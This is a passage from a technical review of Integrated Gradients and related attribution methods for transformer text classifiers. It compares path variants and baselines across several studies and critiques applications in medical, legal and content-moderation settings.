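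Completeness is harder to achieve in practice. With ordinary Integrated Gradients on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, increasing the number of points from 10 to 300 cut the convergence gap from 8.1% to 0.7%. With the discretized path, the gap rose from 2.3% to 11.0%, because additional points make the path longer without making it finer. Sanyal and Ren reduced the gap by inserting midpoints between neighbouring points, but these midpoints are again not words.

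They tested the method with a [PAD] baseline on three collections of film reviews: SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. Averaged over the three, the version with the smallest corrections raised comprehensiveness from 0.21 to 0.30 for DistilBERT and from 0.18 to 0.26 for BERT, but lowered it slightly for RoBERTa, from 0.20 to 0.19. Gradient times input had better sufficiency on BERT for all three collections, so their figures are less favourable than their claim that the method beat all its rivals on every measure in eight of nine settings.

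The gains may also depend little on choosing suitable words. When Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, they still got about 90% of the improvement on IMDB and about two thirds of it on Rotten Tomatoes with DistilBERT, measured by the change in the log of the label's probability. They found a weak average correlation (0.32) between a path's closeness to real words and its results, but each correlation in that average was computed from only three methods.

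### Other paths

Sinha Roy and Kundu objected that the discretized path can stray far from the straight line. Their version marks evenly spaced points on the line, looks for a real word near each, and applies the same corrections. It usually did better than both older methods on removal tests, but took about six times as long as Integrated Gradients for the same number of steps. With 10 steps, it took as long as Integrated Gradients with 60 and had higher comprehensiveness on Rotten Tomatoes (0.285 against 0.242).

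They also changed the baseline from [PAD] to [MASK]. Their SST2 figures for ordinary Integrated Gradients are identical to those that Sanyal and Ren obtained with [PAD], so the comparison seems to combine the effects of the new path and the new baseline. The median convergence gap was 15% to 31%, depending on the model and dataset, well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* takes a path designed for images and tests it on text. The path splits the difference between input and baseline into components and adds the largest first, which in a picture tend to be the broad shapes. A table of token embeddings has no comparable order, and a strict version of the path did worse than the straight line in three of four tests on DistilBERT and BERT. The exception was a larger BERT on IMDB, where gradient times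 input beat both paths.

### One word at a time

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (by Enguehard) addresses a different problem, which is that a straight path changes every word at once. At the midpoint, each word is halfway between the baseline and the original, so the sentence's meaning may be unlike the original's. The discretized path has a similar problem because it replaces all the words at once with different ones. The sequential method changes one word at a time and leaves the others intact.

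For word $i$, the baseline $\bar{x}^{i}$ is the real text with that word replaced by [MASK]. The attribution of entry $j$ in the word's embedding is

$$S_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^{i}_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^{i} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^{i})\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha.$$

The word's score is the sum over its entries, rescaled by the overall size of the scores. The method keeps implementation invariance and a form of completeness that applies to each word separately:

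$$\sum_j S_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{i}).$$

The right side is how much the output changes when [MASK] replaces the word, so ranking the words doesn't require the integral. One forward pass for the full text and one for each masked word give the exact totals that the method approximates with dozens of gradients per word.

The scores of different words no longer add up to a meaningful total. In the "not good" model, $F(n,g) = g - 2ng$, removing "not" raises the output from −1 to 1, and removing "good" raises it from −1 to 0. The sequential scores are therefore −2 and −1, which add up to −3, but the output differs from that of the empty text by only −1. However, "good" gets a nonzero score, whereas ordinary Integrated Gradients gives it 0.

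Conversely, the sequential method can give redundant words too little credit. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "dull", "awful" or both. If both are present, removing either one changes nothing, so the sequential method gives each word 0. With the output written as $d + a - da$, ordinary Integrated Gradients gives each word ½.

The paper also states that the method doesn't preserve symmetry. Symmetry can fail between single entries in the embeddings of different words, but it holds in the paper's example of two identical words in a model that treats their positions alike. Masking either word gives the same output, so the two words get equal scores.

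The experiments repeated the design of Sanyal and Ren, with both [PAD] and [MASK] as baselines. Averaging the published comprehensiveness scores over the three collections of film reviews gives:

| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | [PAD] | 0.215 | 0.182 | 0.184 |
| Discretized | [PAD] | 0.288 | 0.196 | 0.250 |
| Sequential | [PAD] | 0.476 | 0.336 | 0.368 |
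| Integrated Gradients | [MASK] | 0.440 | 0.400 | 0.318 |
| Discretized | [MASK] | 0.320 | 0.224 | 0.262 |
| Sequential | [MASK] | 0.456 | 0.402 | 0.382 |

With [PAD] as the baseline, the sequential method scored by far the highest. Switching to [MASK] roughly doubled the scores of ordinary Integrated Gradients, which then beat the discretized method on all three models and nearly matched the sequential method on DistilBERT and RoBERTa. In these tests, the choice of baseline affected the scores of ordinary Integrated Gradients more than routing the path through real words did.

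The sequential method also has an advantage in removal tests, because it scores each word by the effect of removing it. Hase et al. and Madsen et al. had already found that methods tend to do well on tests that use the same operation they do.

### The gain that disappeared

Aghababaei and colleagues compared the sequential method with ordinary Integrated Gradients on BERTAgent. The sequential method improved only comprehensiveness, not sufficiency, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP did worse than both. The researchers left out the discretized method because it takes a lot of computation and had not consistently improved results on RoBERTa.

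The exception for short texts makes sense because the researchers compared text lengths by removing 20% of the tokens, which is only one or two tokens in a text of ten or fewer. A method that scores tokens by removing them one at a time is then almost measuring the test result directly. In a longer text, the test removes many tokens together, and removing them one at a time misses the effects of redundancy.

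The comparison differed slightly from the one Enguehard had recommended. The researchers ran the sequential method from a zero baseline instead of [MASK], and used only 50 steps on the three collections of longer texts, compared with 300 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. The number of steps probably mattered little, since it had made no visible difference to the removal results for the ordinary method. The result also fits the earlier table, where the two methods were practically tied on RoBERTa with [MASK].

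On the very short tweets, the sequential method took 4.66 seconds per text and ordinary Integrated Gradients took 0.45. The ratio grows with the length of the text because each word needs its own path. With the same number of steps per path, the sequential method would take about 40 times as long as ordinary Integrated Gradients on a 40-word text. In the 2023 experiments, explaining 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days for BERT, or more than three and a half minutes per review. Masking each word once would remove most of this computing time.

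*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) reports large gains over eleven other methods, but Integrated Gradients is not among them, so the results don't help to settle which method is best.

### Why the verdicts on [MASK] conflict

[MASK] did well on planted cues in BERT and worst on the removal tests with BERTAgent. One might suspect that [MASK] suits BERT but not RoBERTa, or that it suits planted cues but not removal tests. The table above contradicts both explanations, because on a removal test RoBERTa gained about as much from [MASK] as DistilBERT did, and more than BERT did. The main differences between the three studies are these:

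| | *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* | *Sequential Integrated Gradients* | Aghababaei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT | DistilBERT, RoBERTa, BERT | BERTAgent, based on RoBERTa |
| Task | Sentiment and toxicity labels | Sentiment labels | Agency score |
| Measure | Finding planted tokens | Removing words | Removing words |
| Tokens ranked by | Signed score | Apparently signed score | Absolute score |
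| Steps | 100 or 1,000 | 50 | 300 |
| [MASK] compared with | Zero and [PAD] | [PAD] | Zero, [PAD] and mean |
| Result for [MASK] | Better than zero on single-token cues, mixed against [PAD] | Much better than [PAD] | Slightly worse than the others |

The advantage of [MASK] in the sequential study probably doesn't come from using the same token as the baseline and as the replacement for removed words. Gradient times input uses no baseline, so its scores should differ between the [PAD] and [MASK] runs only if the test itself changed. Its comprehensiveness stayed practically the same on BERT and DistilBERT. Sanyal and Ren, whose measures the study follows, compute comprehensiveness by deleting words without replacing them. The study's log-odds for gradient times input did change, from −0.454 to −0.263 with BERT on SST2, presumably because that test replaces words with the baseline token. Log-odds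 comparisons between the two baselines are therefore unreliable.

The conflict more likely comes from how the studies rank tokens. The averages published in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* suggest that a zero baseline often gave the planted cue one of the most negative scores in the text. A signed ranking puts such a token near the bottom, but a ranking by absolute value puts it near the top. Aghababaei and colleagues ranked by absolute value, so a baseline that finds the important tokens but gets their signs wrong would do well in their tests. This could make zero and [PAD] look better there than in the other two studies. This explanation is a guess that could be tested by ranking the same scores both ways.

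Results may also depend on where in the model the interpolation starts, and this may differ between the two studies that used a zero baseline. On planted cues in BERT, attributions from the zero baseline matched gradient times input, as expected if layer normalisation cancels the scaling of the whole embedding. In BERTAgent, the convergence gaps with a zero baseline were small, so this cancellation cannot have happened there. None of the published descriptions states clearly whether the path begins before or after the normalisation.

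The task could also contribute. BERTAgent outputs a continuous score where 0 means no agency, and its score for a zero vector was usually close to 0. A two-label classifier has no equally natural neutral output. Exposure to [MASK] during training may also matter, since fine-tuning normally involves no masked tokens.

One experiment could separate most of these causes. A researcher would fine-tune both BERT and RoBERTa on both sentiment and agency, with several random seeds each, and plant the same artificial cues in all the training sets. In the agency data, one invented token could set the score to 0.5 and another to −0.5. For every model, the researcher would compute Integrated Gradients from zero, [MASK] and [PAD] baselines, once on the word embeddings and once after layer normalisation. They would then test the same attribution scores on both cue recovery and word deletion, using signed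 and absolute rankings for each.

If the studies disagree because they rank scores differently, the zero baseline should outperform [MASK] on planted cues once scores are ranked by absolute value. If the task explains the disagreement, [MASK] should do better than zero on sentiment and worse on agency within the same type of model. If the order of the baselines changes only with where the interpolation takes place, the studies were comparing different methods under the same name. Fine-tuning extra copies of the models on partly masked texts would test whether [MASK] works better as a baseline after more training on masked input. The ranking question is the easiest to answer, because anyone who still has the scores from the planted-cue experiments can re-sort them without running a model.

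## Use in medicine, law and moderation, and what readers make of it

Some researchers in medicine, law and content moderation use Integrated Gradients to describe what their classifiers rely on. As in the experiments, their conclusions depend on the choice of baseline, whether scores keep their sign, and whether anyone changes the highlighted words and reruns the classifier.

### A ranking without a direction

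Fan and colleagues wanted to know which words in a scan report led their classifier to predict a malignant kidney tumour. Their data cover 967 patients, 74% of whom had malignant tumours. They scored the words in each test report using the absolute sums described earlier and kept the 15 highest-scoring words. They then averaged each word's score over the reports in which it made the top 15, and then over five trained versions of the classifier.

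They describe the result as a bar chart in which a longer bar means a stronger contribution towards "malignant". But their examples of high-scoring words also include "unchanged" and "simple", from a report of "multiple unchanged bilateral renal simple cysts" that the classifier correctly labelled benign. Those words probably counted against malignancy. An invented example with two attributions per word shows how absolute sums hide this:

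| Word | Attributions | Signed sum | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| huge | +0.30, −0.10 | +0.20 | 0.40 |
| simple | +0.10, −0.30 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| kidney | +0.25, −0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

"Huge" and "simple" get bars of equal length, and "kidney" ranks first although its attributions cancel out.

The averaging can also put a rare word on the final list, like "zanzibar" in the earlier example, because it leaves out the reports in which a word missed the top 15 and, as described, sets no minimum number of reports.

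The study did test the report text as a whole. Removing it lowered the best model's AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one) from 0.813 to 0.779. This supports the study's main conclusion, that combining reports with health records improves prediction, but the comparison didn't test any particular word. To find out whether "huge" is associated with malignancy, the researchers could count the diagnoses of patients whose reports contain it.

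Unsigned scores also cause difficulties in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, which predicts what will happen at the next proceeding in a criminal case, such as a guilty plea. The data are 2,533 cases from one US city. A BERT model that the researchers did not fine-tune turns the clerk's notes into 768 numbers, and the classifier combines these with ten other groups of inputs. Integrated Gradients scores each group as a whole. Here are five of the groups, with a last column that divides each group's attribution by its size:

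| Input group | Numbers in the group | Average attribution | Attribution per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's notes | 768 | 110.66 | 0.14 |
| Current charges | 192 | 41.97 | 0.22 |
| Defendant's race, gender and age | 32 | 3.60 | 0.11 |
| Type of court | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Number of prior cases | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

According to the paper, larger groups tend to get larger totals. Dividing by size moves the notes from first to fourth among these five groups, though that may not be the right correction.

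An ablation supports the paper's conclusion that the notes matter most. Leaving them out lowered the F1 score from 0.572 to 0.534, while leaving out the defendant's demographics lowered it only to 0.568. The attributions are less reliable for lower-ranked groups. When the researchers changed one attribute at a time and reran the model, the number of prior cases shifted the predicted probabilities most (by 0.0032 on average), followed by age (0.0017) and race (0.0009). Yet the number of prior cases has the lowest total attribution of all eleven groups, far below the group that contains age and race.

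### Missing baselines

The court paper doesn't state its baseline, but the choice of baseline could explain the low attribution for prior cases. The researchers used Captum, whose default baseline is zero. If they kept that default, prior cases scored exactly 0 for every defendant who had none, because the input matched the baseline. A clean record would then count as missing information, even if it affected the prediction.

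Fan and colleagues don't state a baseline either. Dhara and Sheth analyse a RoBERTa classifier of toxic comments in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) and state neither the baseline nor the number of steps. If both studies used Captum's default baseline for layer Integrated Gradients, Fan and colleagues compared each report with a row of [PAD] tokens, while Dhara and Sheth compared each comment with a row of `<s>` tokens, which normally mark the start of a text.

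Comparisons between methods are also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025) trained a German medical BERT model on 72,680 applications for care benefits to predict how much care a person needs, overall and in six areas of life such as mobility. They removed the top-scored tokens one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. Removing the tokens that layer-wise relevance propagation scored highest reduced accuracy the most, with Integrated Gradients a distant second.

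The article says that Integrated Gradients typically starts from zero embeddings or padding, but doesn't say which the researchers used. In the planted-cue experiments on BERT, a zero baseline did much worse than a [MASK] baseline on single-token cues. The large gap in the care study could therefore be due as much to a poor baseline as to a weakness of the method.

Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) report their settings more fully in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*. Their BioLinkBERT classifier classifies medical studies as methodologically rigorous or not. They used 30 steps and a baseline of 512 [PAD] tokens, to which the classifier assigned an 11.7% probability of being rigorous. Since 41.5% of the studies in their sample were rigorous, they warn that the baseline is not neutral and may inflate the importance of words that favour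 "rigorous".

The arithmetic supports their concern. If the scores explain the probability, the token scores add up to 0.833 for a study with a 95% probability of being rigorous, but only −0.067 for a study with a 5% probability. With a baseline output of 50%, the totals would be 0.45 and −0.45.

The five studies report the following:

| Study | Baseline | Steps | Test of what the scores identified |
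|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Not stated | 50 | Left out whole inputs, not words |
| *From Arraignment to Resolution* | Not stated | Not stated | Left out some input groups |
| Dhara and Sheth | Not stated | Not stated | None; they interpreted selected cases |
| Şerbetci and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Removed tokens |
| Zhou and colleagues | [PAD] | 30 | Masked tokens |

### Equal test results, different highlights

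Zhou and colleagues tested their explanations on 200 studies, deliberately including many that the classifier found difficult. They masked the tokens with positive scores in order of importance and recorded how far the probability of "rigorous" fell. They did the same with the negative tokens and recorded how far it rose. Besides Integrated Gradients and SHAP, they tested GPT-4o, an older language model, which chose tokens to mask, received the classifier's new outputs and then scored every token. One version of its prompt included the tokens themselves, and the other gave only their positions. Higher is better:

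| Method | All tokens | Tokens for "rigorous" | Tokens against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, with the tokens | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

Integrated Gradients did better than SHAP on words that favour "rigorous" and worse on words against it, as one might expect because its baseline leans towards "not rigorous". The study did not compare the methods with a random order, but GPT-4o's results suggest that masking tokens in a poor order changes little. The good results for the other two methods are therefore unlikely to come just from gaps in the text.

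Integrated Gradients and SHAP were practically tied overall, but their token scores had a correlation of only 0.37. Two people using different methods could see quite different highlights in the same abstract, and the test result would give no reason to prefer one. The methods agreed on some frequent words, including "randomly", "blind", "cohort" and "pilot", which fit the criteria that human appraisers use. The test supports the claim that the highlighted words matter as a group, but not the claim that any particular word matters.

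### Interpreting selected cases

Dhara and Sheth chose to interpret individual cases instead of measuring faithfulness. They trained their classifier on 20,000 comments from news sites, and it labelled 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, only slightly more than the 92% it would have got right by labelling every comment non-toxic. It found 196 of the 316 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

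One study of toxic comment classification concludes that SHAP concentrates on single words, while Integrated Gradients captures more context and longer-range dependencies. The main evidence for the claim about Integrated Gradients is one comment, which the classifier correctly labelled non-toxic with a probability of 0.997. The top tokens were "away" (0.221), "war" (0.195), "to" (0.165) and "firms" (0.105). But one score per token can't show that the classifier connected two distant words. Widely spread scores could also result from a poor baseline or too few integration steps, and the study doesn't report which baseline or how many steps it used.

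They also criticize SHAP for sometimes highlighting a single loaded word in a harmless comment that the classifier flagged. This criticism confuses the explanation with the classifier, which may have flagged the comment because of that word. One could test this by replacing the top-scored word in each of the 118 wrongly flagged comments and counting how many the classifier still flags.

### Film reviews and hate speech

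People often use a classifier on texts unlike its training data, so it matters whether explanations remain faithful on those texts. Firmawan and Darnoto addressed this question in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (July 2026), using IMDb film reviews and Twitter posts labelled for hate speech. They trained four transformers separately on each dataset and compared SHAP with attention weights. They did not test Integrated Gradients.

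They masked the five top-scored tokens in 200 texts per dataset. The average change in the classifier's confidence, in percent, was:

| Model | Reviews: SHAP | Reviews: attention | Posts: SHAP | Posts: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.7 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | 47.1 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
| DistilBERT | 38.5 | 26.1 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| DeBERTa | 49.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 25.1 |

SHAP beat attention every time, though a masking test favors SHAP. Masking had a smaller effect on the posts than on the reviews, which Firmawan and Darnoto attribute to slang and to meaning that depends on context. Class balance might be the reason. Only 5.8% of the posts are hate speech, and a classifier may label a post harmless because it contains nothing hateful. Masking a few words of such a post should then change little, even if the explanation is good. Text length can't be the reason, since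 five tokens are about a quarter of an average post but only 2% of an average review.

The study reports that DeBERTa reached an accuracy of 91.3% on the posts and an F1 score, averaged over the two classes, of 89.8%. These figures can't both be right if 5.8% of the test posts are hate speech, because an accuracy of 91.3% would then allow an average F1 of at most about 76%. Either the test set had a different mix of posts or some of the figures are wrong, which makes the results for the posts less reliable.

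Firmawan and Darnoto then measured how consistent the token rankings were on 50 neutral sentences, such as "This situation seems difficult to understand." The rank correlations were 0.55 to 0.64 for SHAP and 0.36 to 0.47 for attention. They define this measure as the correlation between SHAP's ranking and attention's, but that would give one value per model, not separate values for SHAP and attention. The reported values are more likely correlations between the review classifier's rankings and the hate-speech classifier's under each method.

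If the two classifiers learned different tasks, a low correlation between their explanations isn't necessarily a fault. KeyBERT would achieve a correlation of 1 because it ignores the classifier.

### Choosing keywords, LIME and SHAP over gradients

Gradient-based attribution can be awkward to apply to a system with several parts. In *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khan and colleagues (2026) combined BERT and RoBERTa to identify sensitive documents among 16,000 US diplomatic cables. Their system processes the beginning and end of each document separately. They rejected gradient-based attribution because BERT runs twice per document, and standard tools would mix up the two runs.

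This limitation comes more from the tools than from Integrated Gradients. A developer could compute the embeddings for both parts of the document, then interpolate them together and score each part's tokens separately. A harder problem is that a language model makes the final decision on 289 documents where other parts of the system give conflicting results. Gradients can't easily pass through the model's written answer, whereas LIME and SHAP need only the final output.

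Zainab and colleagues combined keywords, LIME and SHAP, and demonstrated the method on ten documents. A small language model receives the highlighted evidence, the document and the assigned label, and writes a justification in plain language. Because it already has the label, it could write a convincing justification for a wrong one. The researchers have not tested whether the explanations are faithful or whether reviewers find them useful, and they recommend treating them as diagnostic aids. The explanations don't affect the system's classification accuracy, but the paper's claim that they "support auditable deployment" relies on them being faithful and useful.

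### What people see in the words

The care study shows how far a reader's impression can differ from a removal test. One of the researchers judged the top 20 phrases for each of the seven predictions, 140 phrases per method. A phrase counted as correct if it belonged to the area of life it was listed under. The lists came from thousands of applications, and the researchers pooled the scores in two ways. One was a plain average, which mostly selected phrases that occurred only once. The other favoured phrases whose importance was concentrated in one area:

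$$I^{H} = \left(1 - \frac{H - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I.$$

Here $I$ is a phrase's total positive score for one area, and $H$ is the entropy of its scores across the seven predictions, which is highest when the scores are equal. A phrase keeps its full score if it matters only for mobility and gets 0 if it matters equally for all seven predictions.

With this weighting, the rater judged 87% of the phrases from Integrated Gradients correct and 86% of those from layer-wise relevance propagation. In the removal tests, however, relevance propagation did far better on single texts, and removing tokens in the order of the weighted Integrated Gradients list affected the classifier about as little as removing them at random. A list can therefore look sensible to someone who knows the subject even though its ranking is a poor guide to what the classifier uses. The ratings come from a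 single member of the research team, who judged each phrase's topic, not its effect on the prediction.

Readers can also find a reason for almost any word. In *Predicting which patients with cancer will see a psychiatrist or counsellor*, Nunez, Leung and colleagues (2024) used Integrated Gradients to select sentences from cancer consultations that pointed towards a later visit. The classifier was a convolutional network, which had outperformed BERT. They grouped the sentences by topic and used KeyBERT and a language model to help describe the groups. Two of the 20 topics for seeing a psychiatrist concerned peripheral oedema, or swelling of the limbs. They suggest steroids might explain this, since the drugs can cause both swelling and psychiatric symptoms.

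That is medically reasonable, but one of the two topics was the absence of oedema, and others were clear lungs and normal nerve examinations. Such sentences may be common in consultation notes. Running the same analysis on low-scoring sentences would show which topics distinguish the classifier's evidence from ordinary notes. Nunez and colleagues mention this possibility and advise caution because the technique is new.

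These judgements and the psychologists' ratings of BERTAgent's highlights don't measure whether highlights help people do a task. Zafar and colleagues came closer to measuring this by having people label texts, but they found no significant difference between highlighted sentences and highlighted tokens.

A trial of usefulness would need a group with no highlights, a group with real highlights and a group with random ones. Take the 314 comments that Dhara and Sheth's classifier flagged, 118 of them wrongly. Suppose the groups reviewed these flags with the following results:

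| Highlights | Wrong flags reversed | Correct flags reversed | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 98 |
| Random words | 50 | 15 | 83 |
| Real scores | 60 | 20 | 78 |

Real highlights would prevent 20 errors compared with no highlights, but random ones would prevent 15, perhaps because any colouring makes people read more carefully. The scores themselves would therefore account for only five of the 20 prevented errors. The trial could also ask moderators whether the classifier would still flag a comment if someone replaced the highlighted word. Their answers would show whether the highlights had helped them understand the classifier, which is different from helping them judge the comment.

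### Errors that a word list can reveal

Word lists can still help find mistakes in the data. The raw diplomatic cables contained leftover classification marks, such as "(C)" for confidential. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 99.0% accuracy on these cables, but only 86.3% after the researchers removed the marks. They also checked the top 15 words for each class in the cleaned cables and found no classification terms.

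Anyone who knows such documents would recognise "(C)" in a keyword list as a mark that leaks the label. The list is useful here even if it isn't a faithful explanation, because removing the marks and retraining the classifier measures their effect directly.

Even when all the highlighted words look relevant, a classifier may be using a shortcut they don't show. Sensitive cables had a median length of 276 words, compared with 64 for the others, so a classifier could have used length as a cue without any highlighted word revealing it. Zainab and colleagues checked this separately by training a classifier on length alone, and it was much less accurate than every other model they tested.
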